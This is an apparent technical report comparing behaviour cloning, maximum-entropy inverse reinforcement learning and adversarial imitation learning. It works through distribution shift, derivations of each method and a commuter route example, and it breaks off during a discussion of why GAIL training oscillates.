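# Behaviour cloning, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation learning compared: distribution shift, cost and scalability

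## Learning from demonstrations: the three methods and the terms of the comparison

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning where a program learns how to act from recordings of someone doing the task. Each recording, called a demonstration, contains the sequence of situations the demonstrator met and the actions they took. The demonstrator is called "the expert", but may be a person, a hand-written controller or another trained program, and may be far from perfect. Behaviour cloning (BC) copies the expert's actions directly. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) infers a goal that would explain the actions. Adversarial imitation learning (AIL) trains a program until a second program can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Researchers developed all three largely for robots and vehicles, but behaviour cloning now has a much larger use in language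 models, because training a model on example answers takes the same form.

The alternative to demonstrating a task is to write down its goal. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. This suits board games, where the goal is to win and anyone can check who won. Driving has no such score. An engineer who rewards a car for arriving early will get speeding, and adding a very large penalty for collisions may produce a car that never moves. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that programs can exploit a hand-written reward in ways its designer never wanted, and that learning by trial and error can be expensive or dangerous on a real machine. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and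 colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that experts know how to demonstrate a task even when they have no idea how to program it. For example, most commuters could supply an hour of acceptable driving, though very few could write out what made it acceptable.

Demonstrations are not always the better choice. Gammelli and colleagues note that reinforcement learning may do better where a good simulator makes trials easy and safe to run. An inconsistent or mediocre expert is also a poor model to copy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that imitation learning generally aims to reproduce the expert's behaviour, not surpass it, although some methods add ways to do better than the expert.

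### The terms, on a drive to work

At each moment of a twenty-minute drive to work, the car is in some state, which includes its position, speed and lane, the colour of the light ahead and the positions of the other cars. The driver picks an action, such as a steering angle and pedal pressure, and the world moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, at an amber light fifty metres away, a policy might give braking a probability of 0.8 and carrying on a probability of 0.2. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produced. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions in one run, each of which could be a mistake. At ten decisions a second, the drive has a horizon of 12,000.

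These definitions follow the standard framework, the Markov decision process, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains for beginners. The framework assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A real driver sees only part of the scene, so designers usually give the program some recent history along with the current view.

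Much of the comparison depends on two resources that are easy to confuse, an environment model and environment interaction. An environment model is a known set of probabilities for the next state, given the present state and action. For a car braking hard on a wet road at 50 km/h, it would give the probability of each position and speed a tenth of a second later. Environment interaction means running the learner's own policy, on a road or in a simulator, and recording what happens. It can be available without a model, as when someone can play a video game without limit but isn't given these probabilities. With a model, a learner can calculate good behaviour without driving. Many reinforcement learning methods never need the probabilities written out, so learning is also possible from interaction alone, by sampling.

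The last term is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. For a competent driver, it is high for holding the wheel straight in the middle of the lane and close to zero for steering hard left with two wheels on the verge. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses a version that gives later visits less weight, and relies on an older result that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. A learner that visits the same state-action pairs as the expert, in the same proportions, has therefore reproduced the expert's policy. Successful imitation can thus be defined in two ways: the learner chooses the expert's action in the expert's states, or the learner's own drives contain the same state-action pairs as the expert's, in the same proportions.

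### What each method takes in and gives back

All three methods address the problem Ho and Ermon state, in which the learner has a fixed set of the expert's trajectories, cannot ask the expert for more, and receives no external reward.

Behaviour cloning needs only the demonstrations. It usually splits the trajectories into separate state-action pairs, shuffles them, and trains a neural network to predict the action from the state, just as one would train a program to label photographs. In driving, the network receives the view through the windscreen and outputs a steering angle or a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the expert's actions as closely as possible. The trained network is the policy and is ready to drive. The method uses no reward, and the learner does not drive until training is over.

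Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish cloning, which learns how the expert acts, from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer why. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the maximum-entropy version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model real drivers' routes. Its inputs are the demonstrations, an environment model and a list of features that might matter to a driver (road type, number of lanes, turns). It learns a weight for each feature, and the weighted features together form the reward. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no route then beats any other. To choose among them, the maximum-entropy method assumes that the expert takes better routes more often but does not always take the best, with a route's probability rising exponentially with its reward. It then chooses the weights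 that make the recorded routes most likely. After every adjustment of the weights, the program must recompute how a driver with that reward would behave. The method produces a reward and a policy that follows from it. The probabilities apply to trajectories. Gammelli and colleagues write at one point of a distribution over reward functions, but their own formulas define one over trajectories.

Adversarial imitation learning needs demonstrations and interaction with the environment, but no model of the environment. The learner drives for a while with its current policy. A classifier, the discriminator, then trains on state-action pairs from both the expert and the learner, and estimates which of the two produced each pair. This estimate serves as the reward for a round of reinforcement learning, which shifts the policy towards behaviour that the discriminator attributes to the expert. The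 cycle repeats, ideally until the discriminator can do no better than guess. Most current methods of this kind derive from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon proposed. The result is a policy, along with a trained discriminator that may or may not be useful as a description of the expert's goals.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In DAgger, the learner acts, an expert labels the states it visits with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. DAgger needs an expert available during training, whereas the three methods learn from fixed demonstrations, so this report uses DAgger only as a benchmark for them.

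### Two kinds of distribution shift

Imitation differs from ordinary supervised learning because the learner's actions affect which states it sees next, whereas a program that labels photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next. Suppose a cloned driving policy steers slightly too far to the right. A second later the car is twenty centimetres nearer the verge than the expert ever was. The demonstrations contain no example of what to do there, so the next action is likely to be worse, and the car moves further from anything in the data. Training kept the average error low over the expert's states, but the quality of the drive depends on the error over the learner's states. This is policy-induced distribution shift, in which the learner's own earlier errors lead it to states the expert did not visit. When the shift makes the total loss grow faster than linearly with the horizon,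 the result is called compounding error.

External distribution shift is a difference in the task, the inputs or the environment between training and use that exists whether or not the learner makes mistakes. For example, the expert may have recorded the demonstrations in July while the car drives in January, the demonstrations may come from a hatchback while the learner controls a van, or the office may have moved across town.

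The two differ in whether a learner that had copied the expert's policy perfectly would still encounter the unfamiliar states. If it would, the shift is external.

The literature often fails to distinguish the two, calling both "covariate shift". Santana, for instance, attributes it to sources that include networks too small to represent the expert's policy, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, delayed controls and imperfect experts. Under the test above, these sources have different effects. A small network or too few demonstrations can produce the first wrong action, from which policy-induced shift then grows. Sensor noise or control delay causes external shift if it was absent when the expert drove. An expert who overshoots corners drives badly but causes no shift if the learner faithfully overshoots them too.

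In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a robot learns to cross a city by copying the turns in an expert's routes, and fails at an intersection the expert never visited. The shift is policy-induced if the robot got there by missing a turn on a familiar route, and external if its owner sent it to a new address. In the external case, flawless copying would not have helped. Gammelli and colleagues use the example to argue for inverse reinforcement learning, since a robot that has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs can apply that preference at an intersection it has never seen.

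Practice in the training environment lets a learner experience the consequences of its own errors, so it can help with policy-induced shift. It does little for external shift, because a policy that has practised only on a dry simulated road has no experience of ice. A learned reward might carry over to an icy road if the expert's goals are the same there, but someone must still compute a new policy from it, which takes a model of the icy road or practice on it.

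### The textbook verdict and the evidence that could test it

Teaching material gives a fairly settled account of how the three methods compare. In the EPFL lecture *Imitation Learning*, Cevher (2025) summarises the strengths and weaknesses of each. Behaviour cloning avoids interaction with the environment but can suffer from cascading errors. Inverse reinforcement learning explains the expert's behaviour but needs many samples and scales poorly. Adversarial methods avoid repeatedly solving a reinforcement learning problem, but the adversarial training makes them unstable. Much of this account already existed when Ho and Ermon argued for GAIL in 2016. They also acknowledged that their algorithm needed about as much environment interaction as training the experts from the true reward had required.

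The claim to test is that BC takes little compute, but its policy drifts away from the demonstrated states; that MaxEnt IRL infers a reward function that explains the demonstrations, but needs a model of the environment and scales badly; and that AIL resists drift, but is unstable to train and needs interaction with the environment.

The claims in this comparison are of different kinds. BC can train without an environment by definition, so no experiment could overturn that claim. Whether a method "scales badly" depends on which version is meant, and versions change. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review in detail five works on inverse reinforcement learning in the broad sense, and four of these, all from 2022 or later, train from fixed data without interaction. So does one of the seven works they class as adversarial. Cevher's overview has a single column for access to the environment, with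 a "yes" for both inverse and adversarial methods, which does not distinguish having a model of the environment from being able to practise in it. The requirement for transition probabilities in the inner step of MaxEnt IRL appears only on a later slide. "Drifts" could refer to what can happen or to what usually happens.

Ross and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse than the expert a cloned policy can do. The limit grows with the square of the horizon and holds for every task that satisfies the assumptions, including tasks nobody has tried. They also point to problems in which the loss does grow that fast, which shows that the quadratic growth is not an artefact of the proof. But these problems are constructed, and the proof does not show how closely a real task, such as driving on a given road, resembles them.

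Simulator experiments measure how the methods perform under conditions the experimenter controls. Ho and Ermon used nine physical control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated humanoid run, each with a known cost function (a reward with the sign reversed). They trained the experts by reinforcement learning on that function, gave the learners varying numbers of expert trajectories, and scored experts and learners on the same scale. This design can show which method performs best with four demonstrations and which with twenty-five. But the controlled conditions also limit what the results can show. The experts are trained networks pursuing a goal that someone has written down, while imitation is usually used because nobody can write the goal down. Practice takes only computer time, and a crash does no damage. Because the learners were trained and tested in the same simulated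 world, the results bear on policy-induced shift but hardly at all on external shift.

A deployed system faces real sensors, real weather and human demonstrators, so it encounters both kinds of shift. ALVINN, a neural network from the late 1980s that learned to steer from camera images, had a single hidden layer of five units, and Osa and colleagues report that it drove autonomously across North America. One such success shows that cloning can drive a vehicle, but it is much weaker evidence for ranking the methods. Engineers seldom test a deployed system against another method trained on the same data and driven on the same road. They also add whatever else helps, which makes it hard to tell how much the learning method contributed.

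## How behaviour cloning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning work

Suppose a commuter records ten drives home from the same junction. On seven she takes the highway, a 10-minute drive, and on the other three a side street, a 14-minute drive. From these trips, behaviour cloning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning both estimate a probability of 0.7 for the highway, but they calculate it differently, and only the second method uses the travel times.

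### Behaviour cloning

A cloned policy π(a | s; θ) has adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest log loss over the N recorded state-action pairs:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

Each term depends on the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. The term is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. For continuous actions such as steering angles, Gammelli and colleagues list mean squared error among the common alternatives. Squared error works poorly when experts act differently in the same situation. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the angle with the smallest squared error points straight at the obstacle.

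A policy for the commuter needs only one parameter, the probability p of taking the highway. The loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). It starts at 0.693 for an untrained policy with p = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 0.611 at p = 0.7. It can't fall to zero because the commuter made different choices in states that the data don't distinguish.

A neural network has too many parameters to solve for directly, so training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the program draws a batch of recorded pairs and computes the probabilities that the current policy gives to the recorded actions. It then calculates how the loss changes with each parameter and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats these steps until the loss stops falling on demonstrations kept out of training.

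Nothing in this loop refers to what happens after an action. One might expect that to make cloning a crude approximation to learning from whole trajectories, but as far as the likelihood of the data goes, it loses nothing. The probability of a complete recorded trajectory is

P(τ) = P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁; θ) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂; θ) × …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the transitions do not contain θ, so their gradient with respect to θ is zero. The parameters that make the recorded actions most likely therefore also make the recorded trajectories most likely, and the program can find them without an environment model or any driving.

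The objective contains no reward either. Gammelli and colleagues describe a variant that multiplies each term by how much better than average the action was, but this requires reward information that plain cloning doesn't need. In the commuter's case, cloning stores the numbers 0.7 and 0.3 without using the travel times.

### From average features to a reward

In MaxEnt IRL, the reward of a trajectory is R(τ) = w·f(τ), where f(τ) holds the trajectory's feature totals and w holds their weights. The commuter's trips have only one feature, travel time. Since many weights fit the same behaviour, Ziebart and colleagues adopted Abbeel and Ng's (2004) more modest aim of finding behaviour with the same average features as the expert's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, behaviour that matches these averages also matches the expert's average reward, whatever the true weights are.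 The commuter averages 11.2 minutes, so if she cares only about time, any other mixture of routes with that average is just as good for her.

This still leaves too many candidates. Suppose there is also a 12-minute road past a park, which she never took. Taking the highway on 40% of days and the park road on 60% would also average 11.2 minutes. Ziebart and colleagues choose among such mixtures using the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most evenly spread distribution that satisfies the constraints. They argue that any other choice would add a preference between routes that the averages do not imply.

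Entropy is −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), summed over all trajectories. To maximise it under constraints, one adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier. Here w is the multiplier for matching the expert's average features f̃, and λ is the multiplier for making the probabilities add up to 1:

J = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + w·(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + λ(Σ P(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero, which gives −log P(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + λ = 0. So log P(τ) equals w·f(τ) plus a constant that is the same for every trajectory, and

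P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(τ))

The multipliers were introduced only to enforce the averages, but they appear in the formula exactly where reward weights would. Maximising entropy makes a route's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the method needs no separate theory of how drivers decide. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

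To find the weights, the method maximises the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, w·f̃ − log Z(w). The slope of log Z(w) is the average of the features under the current P(τ), so the gradient is

f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

or the expert's average features minus the predicted ones. Training stops when the two agree. If actions have certain results, the likelihood has no lesser peaks for the search to get stuck on.

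In the commuter example, suppose the reward is −w times the travel time in minutes and the only options are the two routes she used. At w = 0 both routes have the same reward, so the model predicts an even split and an average of 12 minutes. Her actual average is 11.2. The feature is minus the travel time, so the gradient is −11.2 + 12 = 0.8, and w should rise. A step of 0.1 times the gradient raises w to 0.08, which puts the highway's probability at 58% and the predicted average at 11.68 minutes. The gradient is now 0.48. Further steps shrink it towards zero as w approaches ln(7/3)/4, about 0.212 per minute, where the highway's probability is exactly 70%.

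The policy is the same as the cloned one, but the method has also learned a penalty on travel time that could explain it. Each extra minute cuts a route's probability by about a fifth relative to the alternatives. If roadworks slow the highway, the method can use this penalty to predict new route probabilities, while a policy that stores only 0.7 and 0.3 does not change. The penalty doesn't establish that time was her reason, because the designer supplied time as the only feature.

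The two methods agree here because one weight can produce any split between two routes of different lengths. Adding the park road to the map makes them disagree. Cloning still gives 70% to the highway, 30% to the side street and nothing to the park road. MaxEnt IRL must match the average of 11.2 minutes using one weight for all three routes. That weight is about 0.32 per minute, which gives roughly 55% to the highway, 29% to the park road and 15% to the side street. With those probabilities, she would avoid the park road on ten trips in a row only about 3% of the time, which suggests that she dislikes it for some reason other than travel time. A second feature marking the park road would let the method represent that dislike. MaxEnt IRL therefore depends heavily on the quality of its features, while cloning has a similar problem only if its designer leaves something important out of the state.

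### The backward and forward passes

Nobody can list every route through a city. Twenty junctions with two choices each already give more than a million. The predicted averages have to come from a calculation that moves from state to state, and Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, give one in two passes. The backward pass starts at the end of the horizon:

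1. For the last decision, set the value of each action to its immediate reward, Q(s, a) = w·f(s, a).
2. Combine the values of the actions in each state into a soft value, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over the actions.
3. Move one decision earlier and set Q(s, a) = w·f(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), which is the immediate reward plus the average soft value of the states that could come next.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 back to the first decision. The policy at each step is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

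If step 2 took the largest Q(s, a) instead, this would be value iteration, the standard way of computing the best policy for a known reward. The soft value is higher than the largest action value because it also counts the alternatives. In an example from the 2008 paper, three routes with equal reward lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road before splitting. The soft value at the split is log 2 higher than the value of either route alone, so two thirds of the traffic takes the shared road and each route gets a third. An older kind of model, which scored each action by its best continuation, would give the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each. A drawback of counting alternatives is that recording one street as two parallel lanes on the map raises its predicted traffic.

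The forward pass then works out where this policy leads. It starts from the probability of each starting state, D₁(s), and carries the probabilities along one decision at a time:

Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ Dₜ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summing over states and actions

Adding these up over time gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying those counts by each state's features gives the predicted averages for the gradient. The program then adjusts w and repeats both passes.

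The environment model is the term P(s′ | s, a), used in step 3 of the backward pass and in the forward pass. For route choice it is easy to obtain, because turning left at a junction reliably leads to the road on the left, and any good map contains this information. Ziebart and colleagues built theirs in 2008 from the roads around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states. They described each route by 22 features and fitted the weights to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers. To save time, they compared each trip with a fixed set of reasonably good routes instead of every possible one. On trips not used for training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. A map does not provide the transition probabilities for a car sliding on a wet bend.

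Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same algorithm by a route that connects it to behaviour cloning. With enough demonstrations, adjusting w to match the average features is the same as adjusting w to make the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible, which is the objective of cloning. However, cloning can choose any policy that its network can represent, while MaxEnt IRL can choose only policies that follow, through the backward pass, from some reward. MaxEnt IRL needs an environment model to work out which policy a given reward leads to.

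### Random environments

Everything so far holds when actions have certain results. For random environments, the 2008 paper multiplied the exponentiated reward of each trajectory by the probability of its random transitions:

P(τ) ≈ exp(w·f(τ)) × Π P(s′ | s, a) / Z(w)

Ziebart and colleagues presented this formula as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gammelli and colleagues still give it as the formula for random environments in their 2026 textbook. Gleave and Toyer give an example where it goes badly wrong. A traveller can take a long path that always reaches a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Any traveller who cares about these rewards takes the long path.

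Under the 2008 formula, with no discount on later rewards, the long path has a weight of e (about 2.72), the lucky shortcut has half that, and the unlucky shortcut has almost none. The predicted probability of trying the shortcut is therefore one third. According to Gleave and Toyer, a heavy enough discount makes the shortcut the more likely choice. The formula treats the traveller as able to avoid most bad luck by choosing a better trajectory, but the traveller chooses only the action.

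This can also make the learned reward wrong, which is worse than a poor prediction. Changing the penalty from −100 to −1,000 leaves the predicted probability at one third, so no penalty can account for an expert who never takes the shortcut. The fitted reward would have to account for that caution through some other feature, such as a preference for long roads.

In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues traced the problem to which entropy one maximises. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories is the sum of two parts, the unpredictability of the expert's choices and the unpredictability of the environment. Maximising the total favours actions with uncertain results simply because they are uncertain. Causal entropy keeps only the choices, and counts the uncertainty of each action given what the expert could have known when choosing it:

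H = Σₜ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Maximising this under the same feature constraints gives the backward pass described above. Step 3 of that pass averages the soft values of the possible next states, whereas the 2008 formula in effect averages their exponentials, so one very good outcome can outweigh all the others. With the correct average, the shortcut is worth −49.5 and the long path 1, and the shortcut's probability falls to about 1 in 10²². The two versions are the same when each action has only one possible result. The taxi study modelled the road network this way, so the flaw did not affect it.

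The maximum-causal-entropy policy also has the smallest worst-case log loss of all predictors given only the average features and the transition probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately noisy demonstrations of hovering. An older method did poorly because it searches for a cost function under which the demonstrations are optimal, and none existed. The controller that was optimal for the cost function learned with causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better. That result relied on costs being quadratic, so it does not extend to every task.

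Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) defend the 2008 formula in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They derive it without the original approximation, as the distribution over trajectories that stays closest to the environment's own randomness while matching the expert's features. They also found that the published 2008 algorithm computes the gradient only approximately, which its authors confirmed to them, and that their exact version learned better rewards. Their derivation is sound, but the objection remains because the resulting distribution need not be one that a driver could produce by choosing actions, and in the shortcut example no driver could. Later theory has generally kept the causal version. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for instance, applies it to models of very large populations of interacting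 decision-makers.

### Neural-network rewards

A weighted sum cannot express a reward like "narrow streets are fine except when it rains" unless someone supplies that combination as a feature. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) replaced the sum with a neural network that takes a state's features and outputs its reward. Most of the algorithm stays the same. The two passes use the network's rewards to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Subtracting these from the expert's visits shows how each state's reward should change, and backpropagation turns that into changes in the network's parameters. If the expert crosses a bridge more often than predicted, the network learns to give a higher reward to the bridge and to other states with similar features.

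Wulfmeier and colleagues tested their method on small problems where 30% of the demonstrated actions were random. It matched the best existing methods on an established benchmark and beat them on a new one with a more complex reward. With wider filters, the network could also work from a raw grid map instead of hand-made features. Despite the paper's title, the method's backward pass averages the values of the next states, as in the causal version.

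Gleave and Toyer note that the argument from matching average features no longer applies when the reward is non-linear, but the method can still be justified as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, and it seems to work well in practice. Even with the network, the method still needs an environment model, because both passes use the transition probabilities for every state and action at every update.

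### Learning the reward without an environment model

The gradient needs only the predicted average features, and one can estimate an average from samples. Suppose a car drives around under some known policy q and records its trajectories. These trajectories do not have the right proportions, so the program gives each one a weight, namely its probability under the 2008 formula divided by its probability under q. The unknown transition probabilities appear in both and cancel. What remains is

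weight(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Π q(aₜ | sₜ)

which the program can compute from the current reward and the known policy. Take a driver who tosses a coin at the commuter's junction and ends up with five trips on each route. At w = 0.212, each highway trip counts 7/3 times as much as each side-street trip, and the weighted average comes to 11.2 minutes, as it should.

Relative entropy IRL, which Boularias and colleagues introduced in 2011, uses this technique. Snoswell and colleagues show that it has the same form as the 2008 method, except that it also keeps the learned behaviour close to a baseline policy. Removing the baseline from its estimator gives a model-free version of MaxEnt IRL, but they warn that this version may be biased towards shorter demonstrations.

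Sampling works poorly when q rarely produces sensible trajectories. A car that turns at random will hardly ever get home across a city, so the estimate would depend on the few trips that succeeded. Guided cost learning, a 2016 method by Finn and colleagues, runs a little reinforcement learning after each change to the reward to move the sampling policy q towards trajectories with high reward. It does not have to find the best policy each time, because the weights correct for the remaining difference. Gleave and Toyer say the original version also needed several other techniques to work, including mixing approximations of the expert's trajectories into the samples and using a reward network designed for tasks with a goal to reach.

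These methods require interaction with the environment instead of a model of it. They also use the 2008 trajectory formula, so they are well founded only when actions have deterministic results. In a random environment, they give too much weight to trajectories that earn high reward by luck.

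## How adversarial imitation learning works

MaxEnt IRL produces a reward, but most people who use it want the policy. Ho and Ermon showed that running MaxEnt IRL to convergence and then training on the learned reward by reinforcement learning gives the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's, with a bonus for entropy. An algorithm can therefore search for that policy directly, without finding the reward first. GAIL is one such algorithm.

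### Matching visits by adjusting rewards

In the commuter example, one weight on travel time enforced one constraint, that the predicted average equal 11.2 minutes. Suppose the designer drops the features and gives every state-action pair its own reward. Each pair now has its own constraint, that the learner visit it as often as the expert does. If the learner takes the highway less often than the expert, MaxEnt IRL raises the highway's reward, and if the learner takes it too often, MaxEnt IRL lowers the reward. The rewards stop changing when the learner visits every pair as often as the expert does.

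In optimisation theory, these are dual problems. Solving the problem of finding rewards also gives the solution to the one of finding visit frequencies.

To write this as a formula, let ρ_E and ρ_π be the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. A policy's expected reward is Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all pairs. With so many free rewards and so few demonstrations, the method would overfit, so Ho and Ermon subtract a penalty ψ(r), known as a regulariser. MaxEnt IRL then solves

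max over r of { min over π of [Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − H(π)] − ψ(r) }

The inner step finds the best policy for a given reward, and the outer step looks for the reward that puts the expert furthest ahead of that policy. H is the causal entropy, so the problem with lucky outcomes in the 2008 formula does not arise. The expression is convex in ρ_π and concave in r, which means that the order of the two steps can be swapped without changing the answer:

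min over π of [ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π)], where ψ*(x) = max over r of [Σ x r − ψ(r)]

Here ψ* is the largest amount by which the expert's expected return can exceed the learner's under any reward, after subtracting that reward's penalty. It measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are, so the choice of penalty determines the measure of distance.

With no penalty, the learner must match the expert exactly, because any difference in visits would allow an infinite lead. This works badly with real data. Ten recorded drives leave most positions on the road unvisited, and a learner that matched them exactly could never enter those positions. A stricter penalty allows only weighted sums of hand-made features, so the distance is the gap between the learner's and the expert's average features. This works in large environments but can miss obvious differences, such as trips on the park road when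 travel time is the only feature.

### From a penalty to a discriminator

Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows any positive reward and adapts to the demonstrations. Written for rewards instead of their costs, it is

ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E [r − log(1 − e^(−r))]

and it is infinite if any reward is zero or negative. The formula looks arbitrary until one puts it into ψ*. The two terms in ρ_E r cancel, which leaves

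max over r of [Σ ρ_E log(1 − e^(−r)) − Σ ρ_π r]

Now let D = 1 − e^(−r), which always lies between 0 and 1. Then r = −log(1 − D), and the expression becomes

max over D of [Σ ρ_E log D + Σ ρ_π log(1 − D)]

This is the standard objective for training a classifier, called the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a pair came from the expert. Finding the reward that most favours the expert is therefore the same problem as training the discriminator.

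The best possible discriminator is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). With that D, the objective equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus a constant. This divergence compares each occupancy measure with their average, m:

JS = Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E / m) + Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π / m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's and the learner's state-action distributions is zero only when the two distributions match. Ho and Ermon define it as twice the usual value. Under their definition, it is about 0.042 nats for a commuter who takes the highway 70% of the time and a learner who takes it half the time.

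### The GAIL loop

GAIL uses one neural network for the policy and another for the discriminator, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that D rises on the expert's state-action pairs and falls on the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D), add up the rewards that followed each action, and adjust the policy slightly to make actions with high totals more likely.

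The totals are noisy, so in the third step Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy's probabilities can move in one update. On the larger tasks, each round used 50,000 new state-action pairs.

Adversarial imitation learning differs from cloning mainly in that it sums over later rewards. The discriminator may classify steering slightly too far right as normal, but D is low in the positions that follow, so the action gets a low total and the policy learns to avoid it.

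GAIL gets each next state from the environment, so it needs to interact with the environment instead of using a model of it. The generative adversarial networks (GANs) it is based on produce images without this trial and error, because they can calculate how a change in each pixel would change the discriminator's output. GAIL can't do the same for a whole drive, because an action affects later states through an environment whose equations it does not have.

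The duality result assumes exact optimisation over all possible rewards and policies, while GAIL takes small optimisation steps using networks of limited capacity and sampled data. The result therefore describes the solution GAIL is designed to find, but does not guarantee that training will find it.

### The reward in the two-route example

Because D depends on the learner as well as the expert, the reward changes as the learner improves. Each trip in the commuter example has one decision, so the occupancy measure is the share of trips on each route. If the learner splits trips evenly, the best discriminator outputs 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.583 for the highway and 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375 for the side street. The table shows this case and two others, with the highway's value first.

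| Learner's split | D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.583, 0.375 | 0.88, 0.47 | 0.34, −0.51 |
| 70/30 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0, 0 |
| 90/10 | 0.438, 0.75 | 0.58, 1.39 | −0.25, 1.10 |

When the learner splits its trips 50/50 between the highway and the side street, the highway earns a higher reward, so the learner takes it more often. At 90/10, the side street earns more. At 70/30, the learner matches the expert and both routes earn the same reward, so changing the policy would not increase it. The final reward therefore contains no information about travel time.

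The last two columns show the most common discriminator rewards. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, treat both as functions of the ratio ρ_E / ρ_π. The first is the logarithm of one plus the ratio, which is always positive. The second is the logarithm of the ratio, which is negative wherever the learner goes more often than the expert. Simulator experiments show that the sign matters when a policy can lengthen or shorten its own runs. Chirra and colleagues also had a language model write new reward functions as code, trained a policy with each, and kept those that brought the learner closest to the expert. The best one outperformed the hand-designed rewards on tasks that weren't used in the search.

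The meaning of D varies between papers. In this report, it is the probability that a sample came from the expert. In Ho and Ermon's paper, it is the probability that the sample came from the learner, so their cost log D is equivalent to the reward −log(1 − D) here. Some papers use both conventions. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) write an objective in which D is high for the learner, but their rewards only make sense if D is high for the expert. Implementing both formulas as written would reward the policy for behaving unlike the expert.

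### Why training can oscillate

The table assumes that the discriminator is always the best one for the current policy, but a real one lags behind. If it still has its 50/50 values when the learner reaches 70/30, the highway earns 0.88 and the side street 0.47, so the policy keeps shifting toward the highway even though it already matches the expert. By the time the discriminator catches up, the learner may be at 90/10. The side street then earns more than twice as much as the highway, and the policy swings back.

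These swings need not die out. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, proved this for a GAN with only one parameter on each side. In driving terms, suppose the expert always drives at position 0 in the lane and the learner drives at position θ, measured to the right. The discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ, which is positive when it scores positions further left as more like the expert's. While the learner is too far right, ψ rises, and while ψ is positive, the learner moves left. Apart from a common factor, the rates of change are

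dθ/dt = −ψ and dψ/dt = θ

θ² + ψ² then changes at a rate of −2θψ + 2ψθ = 0, so θ and ψ circle the solution at a constant distance. The slope is steepest when the learner reaches the centre of the lane, so the learner overshoots. If both sides update at the same time in steps of fixed size, θ and ψ spiral outward instead.

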